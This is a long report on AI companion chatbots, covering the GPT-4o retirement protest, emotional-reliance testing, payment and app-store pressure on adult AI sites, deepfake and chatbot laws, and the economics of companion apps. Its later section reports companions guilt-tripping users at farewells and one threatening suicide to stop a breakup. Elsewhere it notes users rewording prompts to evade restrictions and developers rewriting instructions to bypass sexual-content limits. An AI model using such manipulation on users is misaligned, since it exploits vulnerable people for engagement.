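OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and listed less unhealthy emotional reliance among the new model's improvements. Many protesters complained that GPT-5 was cold. They demanded GPT-4o back under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI reversed its decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*.

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English posts that used the hashtag from 6 to 14 August. About 27% expressed a bond with the model, 13% described depending on it for work or similar tasks, and 6% did both. Lai argues that taking away users' choice turned private grievances into a protest about rights, but the analysis of wording can show only that complaints about choice and talk of rights tended to appear together.

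Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts through March 2026. Of the 22,879 that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or an ongoing relationship, 31% its conversational style and 28% the lack of an equal replacement. Only 11% cited the particular help it gave them or a history of working together. A post could be counted under two reasons.

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of GPT models, treats the protest as grief over a lost attachment rather than a rational judgement about lost abilities. That division is too sharp, because someone can grieve for a model and also be right that its replacement writes worse stories.

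### Return and retirement

Users got GPT-4o back, but by late September ChatGPT could switch to another model in the middle of an emotional conversation, regardless of which model the user had picked. In November OpenAI made ChatGPT's newest models warmer and more conversational. Axios' *The risks of giving ChatGPT more personality* (2025) described this change as a possible danger to isolated people.

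On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That would be about 800,000 people if OpenAI meant 0.1% of the more than 800 million people who used ChatGPT weekly in late 2025, and fewer if it meant 0.1% of each day's users. The percentage understates the model's appeal, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying users. If one user in twenty paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose it. The campaign was much smaller, since the posts Wu studied came from 6,270 accounts.

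OpenAI said that feedback from GPT-4o's users "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which had more personality, better support for creative work and controls for warmth. OpenAI might have added a choice of tones anyway, because office workers disagree about how chatty a program should be. GPT-4o's return is harder to explain without users' attachment to it. When OpenAI retired it in February along with three other older models, it gave a special explanation only for GPT-4o. Some of the subscribers who asked for GPT-4o back wanted it for creative work, so attachment was probably not the only reason it returned.

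### From a percentage to people

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of users in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Platformer multiplied the first figure by 800 million weekly users to get 1.2 million people. ChatGPT now has more than a billion weekly users, so the same rate would give at least 1.5 million.

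ChatGPT handled 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025. At that rate, 0.03% is about 5.5 million messages a week, or four or five for each of the 1.2 million people.

OpenAI was looking for signs of harm, such as an exclusive attachment at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations. Its estimate might not include someone with a full social life who says goodnight to ChatGPT every evening, so it doesn't measure how many people feel affection for a chatbot.

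As with safety filters, false alarms can outnumber real cases when real cases are rare. If OpenAI's method wrongly flagged one user in every thousand, two thirds of the 0.15% it flagged would be mistakes. OpenAI acknowledges that small differences in method can change such figures significantly.

### The OpenAI and MIT trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports an experiment on whether the way people use a chatbot affects their well-being. Seven of the researchers worked at the MIT Media Lab and four at OpenAI. They randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice or with an engaging voice, and to have open-ended, personal or non-personal conversations. Over four weeks the participants produced more than 300,000 messages, about 11 a day each.

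The team measured loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, and found no significant effect of the assigned conditions. But participants who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse results, whichever group they were in. The New York Times reports that heavy users' conversations were more emotional and sometimes included pet names.

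The link between heavy use and loneliness does not show that ChatGPT made people lonelier, because the researchers did not control how much people used it. Lonely people may have talked to it more. The trial also had no group that went without the chatbot, so it could not compare using it with not using it.

The lack of significant effects makes large effects less likely but does not rule out small ones. If the groups were equal, about 327 people used each mode. Comparing two groups of that size would usually detect a difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people typically vary) but could easily miss a smaller one.

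### Testing for attachment before release

In October 2025 OpenAI added emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for its new models. An automatic grader checks whether replies break the company's rules on unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. If a user says they prefer talking to AI over real people, the model should respond kindly and encourage human contact. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations, the October version of GPT-5 followed the rules 97% of the time, compared with 50% for the August version.

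Clinicians found 42% fewer undesirable answers from the new GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. In the wider review, which also covered mental health and suicide, they agreed with one another on only 71% to 77% of judgements. A score of 97% therefore measures how well the model follows OpenAI's rules, and experts may disagree about which answers those rules should allow.

By August 2026 OpenAI was also testing attachment in long conversations with simulated users who adapt to what the model writes, scoring every reply rather than only the last. GPT-5.6 Sol broke the rules in 3.9% of its replies, up from 1.1% for the model it replaced. OpenAI considered the two models comparable on this test and saw no increase in replies that broke the rules during trials with real users.

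OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) reports mixed results on emotional reliance for its new voice model. On difficult prompts from real users, the model scored 82% and its predecessor 88%, a difference that was not statistically significant. On prompts that OpenAI generated for the test, the new model scored 91% and its predecessor 72%. The real prompts are probably the better guide to attachment because they include longer histories and more ambiguous situations.

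Anthropic reports on related behaviour under different headings. Its account of how it protects users' well-being focuses on conversations about suicide and self-harm, and on sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Its June 2026 safety report on Claude Sonnet 5 says the model performed similarly to earlier models on prompts about user well-being. A model could pass a test for sycophancy and still encourage dependence by being patient, frank and available at any hour. The two companies' scores are not comparable because each writes its own tests.

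### When a partner's model changes

*Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026) examines how model changes affected people with AI partners, most of them on ChatGPT. It draws on 41,867 posts and comments from the Reddit forum r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a survey of 43 people and interviews with 13. None of the 13 interviewees had set out to find romance with an AI, and their relationships had lasted ten months on average.

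After the switch to GPT-5, some participants felt their companions had less freedom, as if OpenAI had silenced them. One compared the new restrictions to a lobotomy. Others welcomed the change, including one who was glad the companion was no longer "mindlessly sycophantic". Some valued companions that disagreed with them, which suggests removing flattery does not necessarily weaken a bond.

The mood on the forum had been improving slowly before GPT-5's release and declined slowly afterwards. The immediate change was small, and the later decline could have other causes, such as OpenAI switching emotional conversations to other models from September.

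People worked hard to recover their companions. They repeated phrases from earlier chats to bring back a familiar manner, and one used "glow" instead of "love" to avoid triggering restrictions. Several copied their instructions and records of shared memories to Claude, Grok, Gemini or a model on their own computer. One reported that the companion on Grok said the same things as before, only "a little less poetic".

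Lee and colleagues doubt that restricting companion use is the best way to protect people, because participants got round the restrictions and often found the model's suddenly colder replies distressing. But they recruited participants from communities for people with AI companions, months after GPT-5's release in August. People who gave up on an AI partner at the time of the release were unlikely to be there, so the study can't show how many relationships the change ended.

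### Should companies preserve these bonds?

The argument for continuity is that a company that lets people build routines and relationships around a model owes them more than a technically better replacement. Wu argues that before changing or retiring a model, companies should consider whether users can carry over what they value. Many Replika users felt a similar loss in 2023, but a general assistant also has to serve people who prefer a less affectionate chatbot.

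The opposing view is that a product should not encourage such bonds. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites a researcher who warned that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which makes the attachment a safety concern. OpenAI's clinicians also found that the updated GPT-5 gave 52% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. Keeping GPT-4o would have left its most attached users with weaker protection.

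That is a good reason to replace GPT-4o, but it doesn't show that its successors had to be colder. The trial found no significant difference between an engaging voice and a neutral one, although four weeks may be too short to judge bonds that last for months. Pang and colleagues recommend both continuity and "relational friction", which means making an AI partner less effortlessly agreeable. A company could do both by keeping a model's style stable while training it to disagree more and encourage contact with other people.

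Giving users continuity would also require more than one concession from OpenAI. ChatGPT dropped GPT-5.1 on 11 March 2026, less than a month after GPT-4o's retirement, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. GPT-5.1 was the first model that OpenAI said it had shaped in response to GPT-4o's users.

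## Payment networks, app stores and law

OpenAI decided for itself when to retire GPT-4o and whether to allow erotica. Smaller companies have less freedom because they rely on banks to process customers' payments and on Apple and Google to put their apps on phones. Banks and app stores can cut a company off, so their rules influence what AI products offer.

### How a card payment becomes a content rule

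When someone buys a $10 subscription from an adult site, the site's payment processor sends the charge through the site's bank (the acquiring bank) and a card network such as Visa or Mastercard to the bank that issued the customer's card. That bank approves the charge, and the money travels back along the same route, minus fees. The site can't get paid if any firm on the route refuses to handle its charges.

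The acquiring bank bears much of the risk. A customer who disputes a charge can get the money back through a "chargeback", and if the site can't pay, the acquiring bank must. Adult sites draw many disputes, partly because some customers deny making purchases that a spouse has noticed on a card statement. Mastercard treats chargebacks as excessive when a merchant has at least 100 in a month and they equal at least 1.5% of its transactions.

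Banks also fear penalties from the card networks. Since October 2021, Mastercard has required banks that serve adult sites to make sure the sites check the age, identity and consent of everyone shown. That rule is hard to apply to AI images of invented people, who have no identity documents to check. Mastercard also forbids any sale that, in its own judgement, could damage its brand.

A rule that vague makes the firms between the card network and the merchant stricter than the network may intend. Suppose a processor keeps 5% of a site's $20,000 in monthly sales, or $1,000. A single $25,000 penalty would cancel about two years of that income, so dropping the site is safer than arguing over which pictures are acceptable. In July 2025 Valve, which runs the game store Steam, removed some sexual games and said that processors had cited Mastercard's brand rule. Mastercard replied that it had not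 evaluated any game or demanded any restriction. The two statements could both be true, because the processors may have acted on their own reading of the rule.

### Civitai loses its card payments

Civitai moved to a new payment provider in August 2024, which its *Paddle* (2024) presented as a way to add PayPal and Alipay. In October 2025, Civitai (2025) recalled that payment processors had given it an ultimatum that January: "Remove NSFW entirely or lose the ability to process payments."

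Civitai tried to keep sexual material while accepting the payment processors' other demands. In April 2025 it banned content showing incest, self-harm and several fetishes, 404 Media reported, and stopped members from earning money on content that depicted real people. According to Civitai's *From Regex to Real-Time* (2025), the company applied the processors' new categories within hours, using software it had recently adopted to check images against written policies.

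Despite these concessions, Civitai announced on 20 May that its card processor would stop service three days later. The processor left a day early without warning. Civitai's *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) blamed payment companies that label AI sites "high risk" for allowing mature content, even when it is legal and moderated. When members asked why the site kept the April rules after they had failed, Civitai replied that other processors would not talk to it without them.

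That week Civitai also banned all models and images of real people, including fully clothed ones. Its *Policy Update* (2025) called this a condition for continuing talks with specialist payment firms. The company also attributed the ban partly to new laws in the US and Europe, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. President Trump had signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act three days before the announcement. But the Act concerns intimate images, so it can't explain a ban on clothed ones. The payment firms seem to have determined the ban's scope.

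Civitai also said that the open sharing of AI models made processors nervous, whatever the models were for, but sexual content seems to have mattered more. In October 2025 the company opened Civitai Green, a site limited to safe-for-work material, which offered the same kind of open models and accepted credit cards through Stripe. Better moderation may have helped, as Civitai claims, but the original site had the same moderation and still could not accept cards.

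Members could no longer spend free Buzz on NSFW pictures, but they could still use it to train adapters, which the site classed as safe-for-work. The number of people buying Buzz fell 53%, from 29,500 in April to 13,800 in September. After the site split again in April 2026, the mature half accepted only cryptocurrency, according to Sogni, a competitor that advertises itself as an alternative.

Without demand for sexual images, Civitai would have had little reason to run two sites with separate currencies. Its rival Tensor.Art, under similar pressure, adopted "temporary" limits in July 2025 that also covered models of celebrities, 404 Media reported. The limits were apparently still in place when Kamachee and colleagues later looked for sites to study.

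### What the app stores allow

Apple's *App Review Guidelines* forbid "overtly sexual or pornographic material", and Google Play's rules forbid AI apps made mainly for sexual gratification. Neither company forbids romance, so a companion app can offer an AI boyfriend who says he misses the user, but not explicit scenes as its main attraction. Google also requires AI apps to let people report offensive output without leaving the app.

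Apple makes an exception for apps that show user-made content from a website, allowing incidental NSFW material if it is hidden by default and the user turns it on through the website. This gives companies a reason to keep the app tame and put more explicit material on the web, where no app store reviews it.

App store enforcement can be loose. In July 2025 xAI added Ani, a flirtatious anime companion that could appear in lingerie, to the Grok app. Apple's store listed the app as suitable for ages 12 and up.

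### Laws on undressing tools

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which passed the House by 409 votes to 2, makes it a federal crime to publish non-consensual intimate images, whether real or AI-made (Senate Commerce Committee, *TAKE IT DOWN Act Passes the House, Heads to President Trump’s Desk*). Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images, and any identical copies they know of, within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026) can seek penalties of $53,088 per violation.

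The Act does not cover the tools for making fakes, since a site that hosts an adapter is not hosting an image. The DEFIANCE Act would let victims sue people who produce, request or distribute sexual deepfakes for up to $250,000. The Senate passed it unanimously on 13 January 2026, amid the uproar over Grok (Bloomberg Government, *US Senate Targets Sexual Deepfakes Amid Furor Over Grok Images*, 2026). Six months later the House had not voted on it (Riverfront Times, *The Senate Passed a Deepfake Bill in January*).

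The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bars companies from offering AI systems intended to make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. It also bars them from offering systems that foreseeably and repeatably produce either, unless the systems have reasonable safeguards. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026 (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*; Digital Policy Alert, *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*). Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

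This rule clearly bans apps sold for undressing strangers in photographs. It allows general image generators with good filters, even if someone occasionally gets around them, and it allows nude pictures of invented adults. The ban covers only exposed intimate parts and explicit sexual acts, so it does not apply to pictures that put a real woman in a bikini. Many of the Grok pictures that caused the outcry would not break this rule, though they might break others.

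The regulation is least clear about open-weight models. After reports of misuse, a developer must take corrective measures that are reasonable given how it released the model. Alibaba could filter the next version of Wan, but it can't recall the copies people already have. Regulators and courts will have to decide how much the law requires in such cases.

Britain made it a crime in February 2026 to create or request an intimate image of an adult without consent, even if nobody shares it. It has also taken steps to ban nudifying apps, as Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* notes. Italy has acted mostly through privacy law. Its data protection authority fined Replika's maker €5 million in 2025, partly for having no effective age check, and later that year blocked the undressing app Clothoff.

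### Companions and minors

New York's law on AI companions took effect on 5 November 2025. Companies must regularly tell users that they are talking to software, look for signs of suicidal thoughts and refer people at risk to crisis services, according to the law firm Orrick's guide *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). California's law took effect on 1 January 2026 and added duties on governance and reporting, according to JD Supra's *California Companion Chatbot Law Now in Effect*. In California, companies must also remind users they know to be minors, every three hours, to take a break, and take measures against showing them sexually explicit images. Neither law prohibits adults from having romantic or erotic chats.

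Eichen and Leong's *Chatbot laws* (2026) counted eleven states with chatbot laws by June 2026. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) gives twelve but names only eleven, and reports that Arizona's governor vetoed a similar bill. Connecticut's law took effect in October, according to Metaverse Law's *AI Companion Chatbot Regulations*. Laws in Oregon and Washington will take effect on 1 January 2027 and let users sue companies themselves (Mayer Brown, *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws*, 2026).

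Washington's law goes furthest on romance. It restricts "manipulative engagement techniques" aimed at minors, including "mimicking romantic partnership", according to a summary quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. It is unclear how this applies to a 16-year-old who asks for a fantasy quest that develops into a romance with one of the characters. A company could argue that a story the user steered is not a manipulative technique, but blocking the romance would be safer.

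In Congress, the GUARD Act would ban companies from providing AI companions to minors. It would also make it a crime to knowingly offer minors companions that solicit or produce sexual content, according to Sen. Warner's office (2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill 22–0 on 30 April 2026 and sent it to the full Senate, where it was still pending when Covington reported on it. Civil liberties and privacy groups call parts of the bill too broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*.

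The FTC opened an inquiry in September 2025 and ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children and how they profit from keeping users engaged. The agency can demand such information without accusing anyone of breaking the law.

China's internet regulator published draft rules for human-like AI in December 2025. The rules would require companies to warn users after two hours of continuous use, have a human take over when a user threatens suicide, and get a guardian's consent before offering minors emotional companionship. Chinese obscenity law already applies to chatbots. In September 2025 a Shanghai court sentenced two developers of the companion app Alien Chat to four years and to 18 months in prison for producing obscene material for profit. The court found that they had rewritten the model's instructions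 to get past its limits on sexual content. The developers appealed, partly over whether they had "produced" private chats that a model wrote at a user's prompting.

American cases have mostly been civil suits. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed Megan Garcia's lawsuit against Character.AI and Google over her son's death to proceed, and declined to hold at that stage that a chatbot's output is protected speech. The companies agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury decided whether the chatbots had caused the deaths.

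Character.AI had changed its product before the settlement. It first limited under-18s to two hours of open-ended chat a day, then ended such chat for them in November 2025 and offered them tools for making stories and videos instead. The lawsuits probably hastened these changes, although the company also faced questions from regulators and the prospect of new laws.

### Checking ages

Rules for minors work only if a company knows which users are minors. Age assurance can mean asking for a birth date, which children can easily lie about, checking an identity document, estimating age from a face, or inferring it from behaviour, as OpenAI does. In June 2025 the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age verification on websites where more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors, so some erotic AI sites could face the same duty.

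Face estimation sounds like a mild alternative to showing a passport, but the errors are large. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested such software in 2024, and the best program was wrong by about 3.1 years on average. If the errors follow a bell curve, the choice of cutoff has these effects:

| Estimated age needed to pass | 16-year-olds who pass | 20-year-olds who fail |
|---|---|---|
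| 18 | 30% | 30% |
| 21 | 10% | 60% |
| 25 | 1% | 90% |

A site that keeps out nearly all 16-year-olds must also turn away nine in ten 20-year-olds, and it usually then asks those adults for identification. Software tuned for teenagers may do better, but a stricter cutoff always means more adults handing over documents.

ID documents collected for age checks are valuable to thieves. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers who broke into a contractor might have taken ID photos belonging to about 70,000 users, many of whom had sent them to appeal a decision about their age. A similar leak at an erotic chatbot company could link users' names and faces to their sexual fantasies. An outside checker that tells the company only that a user is over 18 reduces this danger, provided it keeps no record of which site requested the check.

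### Less demand, or demand elsewhere?

A person can run an image model at home without a card processor or an ID check, but the evidence is mixed on whether restrictions only push people towards open-weight models.

Civitai's 53% loss of buyers shows that fewer people paid, but it doesn't show that fewer wanted sexual images. People who still bought Buzz had to use gift cards, cryptocurrency or other workarounds. *Beyond the Peak* (2025), an article by a Civitai member, found that members published 12% fewer images in the first four days of July than in the same days of the previous four months. The sample is small and falls around an American holiday. If the figure is roughly right, image-making fell much less than payment, perhaps because members used free Buzz or their own computers.

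There is firmer evidence that the banned models moved. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that members began organising on Discord in early May to save them, before Civitai announced the ban. They reposted about 5,000 on Hugging Face, roughly one in seven of the models of real people that Hawkins and colleagues had counted. Others survive on a site that archives Civitai's models. But a copy in an archive is harder to find than one on a site with millions of visitors and a built-in generator, and nobody has published download counts that compare the two.

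Hugging Face attracts the same kind of demand. For *Unmoderated by Design*, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) put dummy image-editing tools on the site for a week in mid-2026, logged users' requests and returned an error each time. Of 1,081 different requests, 73% were sexual, and 83% of those (about 61% of all requests) were attempts to undress or sexualise someone in an uploaded picture. About 6.7% of the sexual requests targeted a minor.

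The researchers call 73% a lower bound because they did not advertise the tools as NSFW. The figure could also be too high, since a person who gets an error may reword the request and try again, and the study kept no data that would show how many people were involved. The study also does not show that these people came from Civitai. Civitai's banned models were mostly of celebrities, but only 3.6% of the requests involved a recognisable person. People who do move from Civitai to such tools find few safeguards. Of the popular tools whose code Bouchaud and Semenzin examined, 3% checked the finished images and none checked the requests.

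Laws requiring age checks on pornography sites allow a closer measurement of displacement. David Lang and colleagues (2025) compared Google searches in American states with and without these laws. Searches for the largest compliant site fell by 51%, while searches for the largest noncompliant site rose by 48% and searches for VPNs, which hide a user's location, rose by 24%. The percentages have different baselines, so they can't be used to calculate how much demand disappeared, but many people plainly went elsewhere.

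No comparable study has followed the teenagers who lost access to Character.AI's chats. They seem more likely to have switched to another website than to have installed a model on their own computers, which takes some skill and a good graphics card. Skilled hobbyists who make and share models can ignore restrictions most easily, while casual users are the most likely to give up or use whatever site still accepts them. Researchers could test this by comparing downloads of uncensored models in the weeks before and after each new restriction.

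## Business strategy of companion and adult AI firms

Hobbyists who run models at home pay companion companies nothing. Other users rely on a service whose owner pays for the computing and has to cover the cost with money from subscriptions, advertising, investors or another line of business.

### What a user earns and costs

Before salaries, lawyers and marketing, a subscription app's monthly margin on its average user is

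*p* × *P* × (1 − *f*) − *T* × *c*

where *p* is the share of users who pay, *P* the price, *f* the app store's fee, *T* the tokens the average user consumes and *c* the cost per token.

Character.AI charged $9.99 a month and had 20 million monthly users in February 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*. It had about 139,000 subscribers in December 2024, as reported by Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*. About 0.7% of users were therefore paying. If every subscription went through an app store that kept 30%, the average user brought in

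0.007 × $9.99 × 0.70 = $0.049 a month.

If the average user sends 300 messages a month, and the app re-sends 2,000 tokens of earlier conversation with each one and generates a 150-token reply, that user needs 645,000 tokens a month. These cost about $0.23 at the list price of MiniMax's roleplay model M2-her. The app would lose 18 cents a month on each user, or $3.7 million a month on 20 million users, and about 3.3% of users would need to pay just to cover the computing.

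At the same prices, a free user who sends 100 messages a day in long chats that re-send 8,000 tokens each time costs $7.74 a month. That is more than the $6.99 a subscription leaves after the store's fee, so the app would lose money on this user even if they subscribed. A social network doesn't have this problem because another hour of scrolling costs it very little.

Large companies get their costs well below list price. Character.AI handles more than a billion queries a day, according to *Character.AI unit economics mismatch*, a note by Sacra, which researches private companies. With a computing bill of about $7 million a month, the company spends roughly 0.02 cents per query, compared with 0.08 cents in the example. But its 12 million monthly users also average about 80 queries a day each, eight times what the example assumes.

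### Free chat without pornography

Character.AI let people chat for free, banned pornography and hoped its heaviest users would subscribe. Investors led by Andreessen Horowitz valued it at $1 billion in 2023 (Koebler, 2026, *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*). *Character.AI破产启示录* (杨, 2026), a Chinese analysis, puts its peak valuation at $2.5 billion. In August 2024 the founders returned to Google in a deal that also licensed Character.AI's technology. The company then stopped developing its own models and adapted open-weight ones instead.

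Rijo and Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relay the figures below from a court declaration by Colin Adams, who was chief executive when the company went bankrupt. The exception is the 2025 revenue, which is a twelfth of the annualised $30 million that PYMNTS reported.

| Period | Computing cost per month | Revenue per month |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $13.8 million | $0.6 million from subscriptions (January) |
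| 2025 | $10 million | About $2.5 million (July) |
| January to August 2026 | $7.0 million | $5.3 million (August) |

The gap narrowed a great deal, though part of the early spending probably went to training models. Subscriptions made up $2.8 million of the August 2026 revenue. At full price, that is about 280,000 subscribers, or 2.3% of monthly users, three times the earlier share. Advertising, which the company launched in mid-2025, brought in the other $2.5 million.

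The company was still losing $8 million to $9 million a month when it filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Disney, which had earlier demanded that it stop using Disney characters, offered $20 million to license some of the company's technology. Disney had also hired the company's previous chief executive and, according to 杨, about 65 technical staff.

In early December, Smirks and Pangs won the auction for Character.AI's app with a bid worth over $32 million, according to Character.AI's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The bid includes $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The total equals about six months of revenue at the August rate. In mid-2025, PYMNTS calculated that a $1 billion valuation would be 33 times annual revenue.

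The sale needs a judge's approval, and a hearing is set for 7 and 8 December. The sale includes user accounts and chats as well as the app, and 42 state attorneys general want the buyer to be bound by the original privacy promises. Character.AI says that accounts belonging to under-18s will not be transferred.

### Charging for romance

Replika starts charging users earlier. Sacra's *Freemium Reach versus Subscription Revenue* describes a free version with paid access to voice calls, roleplay and relationship modes. This attracts fewer users but earns more from each on average, and people who never pay have less reason to chat at length. Replika's yearly plan cost about $70 in 2023, or less than $6 a month, so its higher revenue per user probably comes from a larger share of users paying, not a higher price. The strategy is risky because it relies on selling erotic roleplay, the feature regulators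 and app stores are most likely to object to. Replika restricted that feature in 2023, including for existing subscribers.

Chai built its own small model for roleplay and stores each weight in four bits to cut the cost of running it, according to Sacra's *Character.AI Loses Proprietary Model Control*. It reached about $40 million in annual revenue with over ten million users. If those are monthly users, Chai earned about 33 cents per user each month, more than Character.AI's 12 or 13 cents in mid-2025 but less than its 44 cents in August 2026. Any lasting advantage Chai has over Character.AI would then have to come from lower costs.

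Web-only adult services sell the sexual content that other services leave out. Sacra's *Stack Ownership Shapes Character AI* argues that permissive rules are part of the product. These services also avoid the app stores' fee. If a specialist card processor took 10%, a $9.99 subscription would leave $8.99, or 29% more than the same sale through an app store. But they lose the stores' audience and depend on the few processors that accept adult businesses. If they rent a model from another company, that supplier can also raise its price or forbid sexual content overnight. Open-weight models remove that risk, which is one reason for adult services to use them.

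### Companions that help pay for a laboratory

MiniMax's character apps, Talkie and Xingye, help pay for its work on general models and a video generator. According to the prospectus for MiniMax's Hong Kong listing, the two apps brought in nearly two thirds of its revenue in 2024 and about a third in the first nine months of 2025. Their share fell because MiniMax's other products grew faster.

MiniMax is the best example of a general model developer earning money from companionship, though the amount was modest. Its losses in those nine months were more than three times its revenue, so investors paid for most of its research. Talkie's main financial contribution may have been showing those investors a product with paying users while the rest of the business was small.

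MiniMax's general models attracted users. Aubakirova and colleagues rank it sixth among open-weight developers on OpenRouter, with 1.26 trillion tokens in 13 months, nearly all from models it released towards the end of that period. Character.AI, by contrast, went from developing its own models to adapting other developers' models, because income from characters never covered the cost of running them.

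### Companions as a feature

Meta put 28 AI characters into Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp in September 2023. Sacra's *Meta's Distribution Advantage Over Character.AI* treats them as a way to keep people in apps that already earn advertising money, so the characters don't have to make money themselves. Meta also did not need to find new users. Because the company did not depend on the characters, it could safely drop them if they failed, and they had little influence on its overall plans.

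xAI used companions to sell a general assistant, Grok. It offered its anime companion Ani first to subscribers paying $30 a month. At that price a subscription can absorb a lot of chatting. It is hard to tell how many people subscribed for her sake. Ma (2026), in *State of AI Apps 2026*, a report from the app-tracking firm Sensor Tower, describes very fast revenue growth for Grok, but also for Claude and Gemini, neither of which sells a romantic companion.

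### How big the market is

Ma estimates that companion apps earned $150 million worldwide in the first quarter of 2026, 12 times as much as in the first quarter of 2023. Revenue rose about 30% from the previous quarter, the fastest growth of any kind of generative AI app, according to the Korean outlet Digital Today. Zeta, a Korean character app, grew fastest.

Gadget Review's *AI Companion Apps Hit $120M as Digital Relationships Go Mainstream* (2025) reports much lower figures from the tracker Appfigures, which estimated $82 million for the first half of 2025 and forecast over $120 million for the year. Sensor Tower's figures imply about $115 million in the last quarter of 2025 alone. The two firms probably count different apps, since neither "companion" nor "character" has a fixed meaning in an app store.

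Appfigures found that the top tenth of the 337 apps earning money took 89% of revenue. The other 300 or so shared about $9 million over six months, an average of roughly $5,000 a month per app.

App trackers estimate what people spend inside phone apps, so they generally miss subscriptions bought on the web and leave out web-only adult services altogether. Many also miss advertising revenue, which was nearly half of Character.AI's total in August 2026. Jacky's *May 2026* (2026), a ranking of AI social apps for the tracking firm Insightrackr, does include estimated advertising revenue.

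Estimates for individual apps can be far off. AppGoblin's *Character AI* puts the iPhone app's monthly revenue at more than $200,000, including advertising, while the company's court declaration gives $5.3 million from all sources. The Android app and the website account for some of the difference, but a 26-fold gap leaves little confidence in the estimate.

The companion market is still small compared with spending on general assistants and coding tools. ChatGPT earned nearly $1.3 billion on phones in one quarter, almost nine times as much as all companion apps combined. In February 2026, Anthropic put the annualised revenue of Claude Code, its programming tool, at more than $2.5 billion, while companion apps were earning about $600 million a year. Even if trackers missed half of companion apps' revenue, the true total would be less than half of Claude Code's. A laboratory assigning engineers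 by revenue would have chosen programming over companions.

### Keeping users

In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026), the 16 young adult participants described AI companions that coaxed them to keep talking, claimed to need their care and pushed the relationship forward. Some companions made unwanted sexual advances, and one threatened suicide when the user suggested ending the relationship. Chen and Hiniker call these "relationship-based deceptive patterns", designs that benefit the product by exploiting people's instinct to look after a relationship.

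The study has better evidence than most interview studies because 13 participants shared screenshots of their chats on a digital board, in response to prompts such as a bedtime conversation. But they chose which screenshots to share and may have picked the most dramatic ones.

Chat logs also can't show that a company designed the behaviour. A model trained on romantic fiction may beg a user to stay without being instructed to, and training on users' approval could reinforce this. Some features are clearly deliberate, such as the one on Nika AI that has a companion write a journal entry about its feelings once a conversation passes fifty exchanges.

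In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas and two colleagues examined 1,200 real farewells on six popular companion apps. The chatbots answered 37% of them with one of six manipulative tactics, such as guilt or a hint about something the user would miss. The team then had 3,300 American adults chat with a bot that answered farewells with either a manipulative reply or an ordinary goodbye. The manipulative replies produced up to 14 times as much further engagement as the ordinary goodbyes.

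The absolute increase is smaller than that ratio suggests, because people who have said goodbye normally write very little more. Participants stayed mostly out of curiosity or annoyance, not enjoyment, and the tactics also made people more inclined to quit the app and speak badly of it.

Such tactics may not be profitable. A company with a flat subscription earns nothing from an extra hour of chat, so it gains only if the tactic stops people from cancelling. A company that sells advertising can show more ads when people chat longer. But in 2026, Character.AI earned about 36 cents from advertising for every dollar it spent on computing. Persuading a free user to stay another hour probably lost money, unless free users were much cheaper to serve than subscribers. The extra hour might be profitable for Meta, whose advertising business is far larger.

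### Why Character.AI failed

Character.AI cited "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). Koebler reports that the company's filings also describe a business that was unsustainable even without its legal problems.

The accounts support Koebler's reading. Monthly revenue of $5.3 million and a loss of $8 million to $9 million imply monthly costs of about $14 million. Computing averaged $7.0 million and staff $2.5 million, leaving $4 million to $5 million for everything else, including lawyers, marketing and any store fees. Without those other costs, the company would still have lost about $4 million a month.

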